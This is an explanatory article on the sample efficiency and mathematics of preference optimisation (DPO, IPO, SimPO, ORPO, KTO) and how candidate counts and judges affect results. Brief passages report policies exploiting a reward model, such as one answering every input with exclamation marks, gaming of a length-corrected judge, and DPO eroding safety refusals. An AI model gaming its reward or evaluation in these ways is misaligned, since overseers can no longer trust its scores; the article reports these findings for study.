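# Sample efficiency of preference optimisation and the number of candidate responses per prompt

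## What preference optimisation is and what counts as a sample

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of several responses to the same request is better. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Preference optimisation only requires somebody to recognise a good response, which for a summary or a piece of advice is often easier than writing one, as supervised fine-tuning requires.

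A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text the model returns. Suppose the model produces four responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Response A is short and correct. Response B is correct but relies on the formula for light scattering. Response C contains the false claim that the sky reflects the sea. Response D is correct and 600 words long. These four are candidates, which are responses sampled for one prompt before anybody labels them or trains on them. A preference label is a single judgement on two responses, such as that A is better than C. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action, which here is a whole response.

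Most methods assume that each response has a hidden score and that labels follow the scores with some noise. The Bradley–Terry model makes the assumption exact. For a prompt $x$ and two responses with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 2.0, D 1.5, B 1.0 and C −1.0, a judge prefers A to D 62% of the time, A to B 73% and A to C 95%. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, called the margin. Adding ten to all four scores would leave every probability unchanged, so you can't tell from comparisons within one prompt whether the whole set is good or bad.

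### Two routes from labels to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. A reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that these numbers, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, make the collected labels as probable as possible.

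The reinforcement learning stage then looks for a policy with high scores that stays close to its starting point. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the objective, which for a single prompt reads

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. Suppose A, B, C and D were the only possible responses and the reference gave each a probability of 0.25. A policy that gives A 0.7 and the others 0.1 each raises the expected score from 0.875 to 1.55, with a KL divergence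 of about 0.45. Multiplying this divergence by the constant $\beta$ gives a penalty in units of score. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, makes those that score better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy.

In reinforcement learning with a reward model, an episode consists of one prompt and one complete response, as Lambert points out, so the unit of experience is a response. The reward model can score as many responses as the developer generates. The 31,000 prompts used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage had no human labels.

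Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the number of labels equals the number of training examples.

Developers now combine these routes with rewards that need no preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 checkable prompts, according to Lambert. The training of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, centred on large-scale training on checkable problems and added preference reward models in the last stage. Lambert's lecture slides, *Pushing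 Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), still list preference fine-tuning as one of three optimisation methods, but describe newer recipes in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one.

Model reports from the past year show how much the choice of training method depends on the task. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps a preference-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, which uses a mixture of verifiable rewards and scores from a language-model judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026) replaces DPO with reinforcement learning against an openly available reward model, with no new human labels, and reserves that stage for open-ended quality, where no program can check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a programmatic check for every prompt in reinforcement learning and omits a reward model because its noise could have dominated the training signal. Preference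 data is therefore used less where programs can check answers, but it is still used for other tasks. The largest laboratories publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how they divide it between preference data and programmatic checks.

### Who supplies the labels

Human labels are noisy, and they are noisiest on the comparisons that preference optimisation uses most. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on two samples from a single policy to about 85% for the most proficient on easy comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Choosing among more than two responses gives a different kind of label. In *Fine-Tuning Language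 Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four responses, and the researchers agreed with one another on such picks about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

An AI judge is a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that this costs less than a tenth as much as paying a human to do it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the judge as a proxy for the probability that a human would prefer a response, and the proxy's biases pass to any model trained on it. The size of the error depends on the task and the judging procedure. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a basic procedure with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than current judges, got 55.55% of maths preferences right, and a multi-stage procedure got 80%.

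A trained reward model can also label preferences. It scores new candidates using very little compute, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched the preferences of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6%. People agreed with one another at a similar rate, but their disagreements partly average out over many labels, whereas a reward model repeats its mistake on every similar response, and a policy can learn to exploit it. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), this happened in two of four training runs against a conventional reward model, and one of the resulting policies answered every input with a string of exclamation marks.

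### Prompts, responses, labels and updates

A dataset with $M$ prompts and $N$ candidate responses per prompt contains $M \times N$ responses and $M \times N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs. A developer may label all of these pairs, some of them or one per prompt, and $L$ is the resulting number of preference labels. The number of training updates is separate, since the model can train on the same pairs once or many times. More updates are not always better, and the Olmo 3 developers found that stopping early mattered for good preference tuning.

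Suppose a developer can afford to generate 8,000 responses. Two ways of spending them look like this:

| | 4,000 prompts, 2 candidates each | 1,000 prompts, 8 candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| Generated responses | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Possible pairs per prompt | 1 | 28 |
| Possible pairs in total | 4,000 | 28,000 |
| Margins free to vary | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Labels at one pair per prompt | 4,000 | 1,000 |

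The increase from 4,000 pairs to 28,000 overstates the gain in information. In the sky example, A beats B by 1.0 and B beats C by 2.0, so A beats C by 3.0. Among eight candidates, seven margins determine the other 21. If a reward model supplies the labels, all 28 comparisons come from eight scores. If people judge each pair afresh, the extra comparisons help average out their noise, but one person's single ranking provides much less information than 28 separate judgements.

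Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response could appear in many separate updates. Putting all pairs from a prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting and saved computation. Response sets this large remain rare in public data. Cho (2026) notes in *Preference Packing* that almost all open preference datasets consist of pairs.

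Responses to one prompt also resemble each other because some prompts are easy and others hard. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, measured the effect on maths problems. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of two responses to the same prompt, then $N$ responses to it are worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

responses to separate prompts, for the purpose of estimating the model's average success rate. Groups of four were worth between 1.3 and 3.7 independent responses, depending on the model. At $\rho = 0.27$, the value for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 8,000 responses above would be worth about 6,300 independent ones on 4,000 prompts and about 2,800 on 1,000 prompts.

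This calculation applies to averages and does not transfer directly to preference pairs. A hard prompt lowers the scores of all its candidates together, and any shared effect cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. The 1,000-prompt design certainly loses variety, because it leaves out 3,000 of the requests.

Experiments that match on one quantity, such as labels, can still differ in others, such as prompts and generated responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses a budget of 175 labels in two tasks. In one, the researchers generated two responses for each of 1,000 prompts and chose which 175 prompts to label. In the other, they generated eight responses for each of 175 prompts and chose one pair per prompt to label. The first task therefore required 2,000 responses and the second 1,400.

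### When "more efficient" is true by one count only

A method that needs fewer labels may need more generation or scoring. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO on the 10% of prompts whose candidate responses had the most varied predicted preferences produced a better final model than DPO on the full set of human labels. The full-data run peaked after 64.4% of its data, so selection reduced the labelled training data needed by a factor of more than six. However, selection requires predicted preferences for every prompt, so it does not reduce the number of prompts or generated responses needed. *D2PO* (2024) reports a similar trade-off. On a synthetic word-collecting task, its method reached a given reward with 100 labels, while a rival needed 300, partly because a model trained on those labels judged further responses.

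Cho's method reduces training time and memory but needs the same prompts, responses and labels. It processes each prompt once instead of once per response, which cut peak memory by between about a fifth and just over a third on three datasets of response pairs. Using the freed memory for larger batches cut training time by at least 37%. The gain depends on prompts being long relative to responses, and Cho warns that training can use more computing resources when responses are longer than prompts, as they are for reasoning models.

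In Kulkarni and colleagues' results, which method is more efficient depends on what is measured. They tuned a few parameters in two ways: with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and with a statistical search that needs no gradients. The median search generated more responses, 123,000 after its initial phase against 101,000 for GRPO, but used about 30% as much training computation. When the search optimised the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, it passed GRPO's final accuracy on that measure after an average of 2,000 responses across the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GRPO cannot train on that measure directly, so this last comparison is uneven.

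### How studies measure the result

Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy on held-out pairs, which is how often they give the higher score to the response that the labeller preferred. Good pair accuracy does not ensure that a model can find the best response in a larger set. In the tests of *You Only Judge Once*, R1-Reward got 68.4% of pairs right but identified the best of several responses only 44.8% of the time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of comparisons, using more responses per prompt in the test set made accuracy a better guide to results when the reward model selected the best of N responses. The benefit faded quickly when the number of comparisons was small, and it was slight for PPO.

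Researchers can evaluate a trained policy by checking its answers with a program, averaging its scores from a reward model, or having a judge compare its responses with those of a fixed opponent. The policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. AlpacaEval 2.0, a common benchmark that measures win rate, has 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge.

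AI judges tend to favour long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked one model to be concise or to be detailed and watched its win rate move from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy was a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\text{model quality} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction difficulty}\big).$$

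Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the opponent's. The same change of instructions then moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement had a p-value of 0.07. The correction matters particularly for preference optimisation. The win rate of one Mistral model trained with DPO, whose entry used best-of-16 sampling, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped eight places.

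Even with length control, judges still favour lists and their own output. Mistral Large scored 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo when Mistral Large was the judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, though the ranking of the five models that Dubois and colleagues compared did not change. The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues raised a model's score from 3.7% to 25.9% by cutting most of its poor responses down to a few characters, and a safeguard in the regression reduced the score only to 12.2%. If the judge that grades the test also labelled the training pairs, a higher win rate may show only that the policy has learned that judge's preferences. The same problem arises with human judges, and the 2019 work on human preferences called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labellers who had trained it.

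Small differences in win rate deserve little weight. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a raw win rate near 50% can reach about 1.8 percentage points. Sampling more responses to the same prompts improves precision by less than the number of responses suggests. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, uses 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, but calculates that these are worth only about 1,716 independent responses and that the published confidence intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. This problem has little effect on Chatbot Arena votes, because users seldom repeat a prompt. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correcting for shared prompts there changed almost nothing, and that models were hard to tell apart because they differed so little.

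## How a pair of responses trains a model

DPO starts from the same objective as the reinforcement learning step in InstructGPT, which is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved this objective exactly in *Direct Preference Optimization* and used the solution to turn policy training into classification on labelled pairs.

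### From scores to a policy and back

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so for a single prompt both parts of the objective fit inside one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right would be a policy if its values added up to one across all possible responses. Dividing by their sum, the normalising constant $Z(x)$, makes it one:

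$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

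The four answers about the sky have scores of 2.0 for A, 1.5 for D, 1.0 for B and −1.0 for C. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives A 49%, D 30%, B 18% and C 2%, and the objective reaches $\log Z = 1.32$. The reference policy reaches 0.875. A policy that gives A 70% and the others 10% each reaches only 1.10, because its expected score is slightly lower than the optimal policy's (1.55 against 1.59) and its penalty is larger. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, and the optimal policy then gives A 99%.

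The formula for $\pi^*$ also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, the log ratio is 0.68 for A and −2.32 for C. Adding $\log Z(x) = 1.32$ to each recovers the scores of 2.0 and −1.0. For a real language model nobody can do this addition, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could produce, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

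The Bradley–Terry formula removes the need for it, because both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ and it cancels in their difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

The constant cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. If $y_2$ answered a different prompt $x'$, the difference would still contain $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x')$, which is unknown and could be larger than the difference in quality. Some methods, such as *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), contrast responses to different prompts, but this derivation does not justify doing so. Within one prompt, losing the constant is harmless because adding the same number to every score changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

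Any two candidates for a prompt can therefore form a training pair. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 opening phrases and built all six pairs from each set.

### The loss and its gradient

Training replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ the developer can adjust, and looks for parameters that make the recorded labels probable. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\Delta$ for the difference between their log ratios:

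$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit score, so $\beta\Delta$ is the pair's margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient for one pair:

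$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

A step against this gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force, and the weight sets the force. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, it behaves as follows:

| Log-ratio difference $\Delta$ | Margin $\beta\Delta$ | Loss | Weight |
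|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair at $\Delta=20$ has about a quarter of the weight of a pair at $\Delta=2$, and at $\Delta=50$ it has almost none, so further passes over an easy pair soon add little. A difference of 20 means that the policy has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 485 million. Small changes per token can produce this, because the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). Over 200 tokens, a difference of 20 is a change of only 0.1 per token.

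The strength of the penalty also affects how quickly a pair's weight falls as $\Delta$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ for summarisation, which gives a weight of 0.27 when $\Delta$ is 2.

The weight also helps keep training stable. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it and only raised the probability of chosen responses while lowering that of rejected ones, the model could degenerate. However, the weight gives mislabelled pairs more influence. If the policy correctly ranks two responses by a margin of 2 but the label reverses them, the weight is 0.88, more than seven times that of a correctly labelled pair with the same margin. Human labellers disagree often enough that a real dataset contains many such pairs.

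Repeated labels for the same pair would stop the margin from growing indefinitely. Suppose many people compare A with B and 73% choose A. The labels for A push the margin up, those for B push it down, and the two balance when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=0.73$, where $\beta\Delta$ equals the true margin of 1.0. With one label per pair, no opposing label pushes the margin down. The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, and the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows without limit.

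### IPO: a fixed target for the difference

Azar, Rowland and colleagues analysed this missing limit in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). If one response always beats another, Bradley–Terry requires an infinite difference in score. The optimal policy then gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting has no effect. Small samples often make a preference look unanimous. If the true chance of preferring a response is 80%, three independent labels all favour it about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous.

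In their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), the score of a response is its average probability of beating an opponent drawn from the model that generated the data. This score lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty keeps its force. At the optimum, the log-ratio difference between two responses equals the difference between their average win probabilities, divided by $\beta$. Azar and colleagues proved that a policy can learn this from single labels by regressing $\Delta$ on $1/\beta$ when the first response wins and on 0 when it loses. Each labelled pair counts once in each order, and the two squared errors combine:

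$$\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2+\Delta^2 = 2\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target is $\Delta=5$, and the loss pushes $\Delta$ back down if it exceeds the target. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the same one is always preferred. DPO then ends with all the probability on the preferred response at any $\beta$, while IPO gives it 99% at $\beta=0.1$ and 62% at $\beta=1$.

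Comparing more responses per prompt does not by itself stop DPO from moving all the probability to one response. Azar and colleagues trained a toy policy on all three pairs from three responses, with labels that formed a consistent ranking, and DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every penalty strength they tried. Given long enough training, the same would happen with any number of candidates ranked by a reward model, since its labels never contradict each other. Real training stops well before that point, and these experiments involved no language model. Azar and colleagues also suggest that training a separate reward model is safer in this respect because developers regularise it in practice, which keeps it from reaching the infinite scores that would otherwise best fit unanimous labels.

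One problem with IPO is that its optimal policy depends on the opponents, because its score is a win rate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. Answer A about the sky wins 70% of comparisons on average against an opponent drawn equally from all four answers (counting a comparison with itself as a tie), but 56% against one drawn equally from A and D. In DPO's theory, the choice of opponents doesn't affect the optimal policy if Bradley–Terry holds. Another problem is that the proof behind the IPO loss assumes the two responses were drawn independently from the same model, so it doesn't cover a pair made from the best and worst of eight candidates.

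The fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response the higher probability if that response's log-probability under the reference was higher by more than $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$ this threshold is a probability ratio of about 150, which two long texts of different lengths can easily exceed.

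### Losses without a reference policy or without pairs

DPO and IPO both need the reference policy's probabilities for every response. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) does away with them. It uses the policy's average log probability per token as the score, and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

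where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length prevents a long response from getting a low score merely because it has more tokens. Suppose the averages are −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$. The expression in brackets is then $0.4-1=-0.6$ and the weight is 0.65, so training continues to push on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly. SimPO has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and developers have to limit drift by other means, such as a low learning rate or a short run.

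Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) folds preference learning into supervised fine-tuning. Let $p(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and $\lambda$ a constant that balances the two parts of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right).$$

The first part of the ORPO loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second raises the odds of that response relative to the rejected one. If the mean token probabilities are 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the second part contributes 0.51 before multiplication by $\lambda$. ORPO needs pairs but no reference policy or earlier fine-tuning stage. Because the model imitates the chosen responses, they have to be good enough to copy, whereas DPO only needs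 them to be better than the rejected ones.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Its name refers to the two psychologists behind prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Relative Preference Optimization* gives the general form of the loss, a weight multiplied by one minus a value function. In full, for a single response with log ratio $\rho_\theta=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$,

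$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_G\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho_\theta-z))\big] & \text{if somebody marked it good},\\[2pt] \lambda_B\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-\rho_\theta))\big] & \text{if somebody marked it bad}.\end{cases}$$

The baseline $z$ estimates the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference, and it is held constant when computing the gradient. The constants $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_B$ let a developer compensate for having unequal numbers of good and bad marks. Training pushes a good response above the baseline and a bad one below it, regardless of which other responses were sampled for the same prompt.

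The KTO gradient is proportional to $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the baseline in units of score. This product peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$ and falls to 0.105 at $u=2$ and $u=-2$. DPO puts the most weight on examples that the policy gets badly wrong, while KTO weights them much like examples that the policy already gets right. This protects KTO from wrong labels but slows learning on difficult examples with correct labels.

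| Loss | One training example | Reference policy | What limits the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Chosen and rejected response to one prompt | Needed | The weight fades as the margin grows |
| IPO | Chosen and rejected response to one prompt | Needed | $\Delta$ reaches $1/(2\beta)$ |
| SimPO | Chosen and rejected response to one prompt | Not needed | The weight fades once the per-token gap exceeds the target |
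| ORPO | Chosen and rejected response to one prompt | Not needed | The preference term fades, but imitation continues |
| KTO | One response marked good or bad | Needed | The weight fades far from the baseline |

Because of these requirements, the same set of candidates can be more useful for one loss than for another. Suppose a checker marks A, B and D as correct and C as wrong. KTO then has four training examples, while the pairwise losses have three pairs, each with C as the rejected response. If all four answers were correct, KTO would still have four examples and the pairwise losses would have none. A ranking from A down to C, however, contains distinctions between good answers that KTO cannot use. Comparisons of the losses depend heavily on tuning and on whether the data consists of correctness marks or rankings.

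### What the derivation assumes

The step from scores to labels assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. If people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time, no scores can produce that cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, so training learns nothing from the labels even though they are quite consistent. Switching to a reward model would not help. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted Bradley–Terry reward have the same optimal policy even when the preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. IPO does not assume that preferences come from scores, but it reduces each response to an average win rate, so it would also treat the three alike if they were equally common as opponents.

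The derivation also searches over every possible policy, while a real network can represent only some of them. Suppose A, B and C are the only responses, and a network must always give A and C the same probability. Suppose also that the reference probabilities are equal, $\beta$ is 1, and people label every pair an unlimited number of times. Reinforcement learning with the true scores averages A's 2.0 and C's −1.0 and gives B 45%. DPO averages A's and C's probabilities of beating B and gives B 40%. Without the restriction, both methods would give B 26%. DPO matches reinforcement learning exactly only if the network can represent the optimal policy. Large language models are flexible enough that developers usually assume they can. But similar responses share most of the network's computation, which limits this flexibility because a change to one response affects the others.

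Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, go further and dispute that $\pi^*$ is the target of the DPO loss at all. Where labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, however, $\pi^*$ does minimise the average loss, because the loss is lowest when the predicted preferences equal the true ones and $\pi^*$ makes them equal. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, include the same result and show that many other policies can share that minimum, which is why the last assumption matters.

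The responses in the data must cover the space of possible responses. If the data compare only A and C, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A policy could divide both by ten, give the remaining probability to an unrelated response, and have the same loss. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty would rule this policy out, because the penalty is very large when a policy favours a response that the reference almost never gives. DPO uses the reference only for the responses in its pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO has the same gap, because both losses keep the ratio of two probabilities near its reference value without constraining the probabilities themselves.

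### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The loss on a pair depends only on the difference $\Delta$, so the policy can reduce it in more than one way. Raising the log probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowering that of the rejected one by 10 gives $\Delta=20$ and a loss of 0.127. Lowering the chosen response's log probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 30 gives the same $\Delta$ and loss, but makes the chosen response about 22,000 times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses while the training loss goes down.

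The probability of the chosen response should sometimes fall. In the optimal policy for the sky example, B drops from 25% to 18% even though people prefer it to C, because A and D are better than B. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompts presented a statement and asked whether the model agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to choose "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to choose "Yes"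 over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". IPO gave similar results.

This happens because of how a language model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each word in its vocabulary. The more closely a word's list matches the embedding, the more probable the word. In a simple example, each list might contain a single number that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is $-1-(-2)=+1$. This lowers the raw score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so the gap widens as required, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The update depends only on how "No" and "Never" differ, because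 what they have in common cancels in the subtraction.

For longer responses, the analysis by Razin and colleagues leads to a similarity measure that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings across the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum across the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the measure, the researchers ranked the pairs in a public dataset by score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the low-scoring groups and, without exception, fell further as the score increased. The number of character edits between two responses did not predict this effect.

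In one of their experiments, displacement weakened safety training. They sampled two responses from a model for each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than compliance, broke ties with a reward model, and trained with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. More than 70% of the pairs contrasted one refusal with another. Sampling more than two candidates per prompt would raise the chance of getting both a refusal and a compliant answer, but the chance grows more slowly than the refusal rates suggest because the model refuses some prompts almost every time.

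Kim and colleagues also trace drops in the chosen response's likelihood to parameters that similar responses share, but they disagree with Razin and colleagues over whether a single pair is enough to cause a drop. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on one pair, the chosen response became more likely and unrelated responses barely changed. When they took a step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute to interference between responses with related meanings. Razin and colleagues followed training over many steps and often used nearly synonymous answers, for which their theory predicts the largest drop. The one-word experiments show that a single pair can be enough.

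### Remedies

Removing pairs that are too similar worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Filtering this way takes little training compute, but it discards at least 85% of the pairs after somebody has generated and labelled them. Adding a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it improved refusals less. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO or ORPO, but both have some protection by design, because ORPO already contains such a term and KTO raises the probability of each good response individually.

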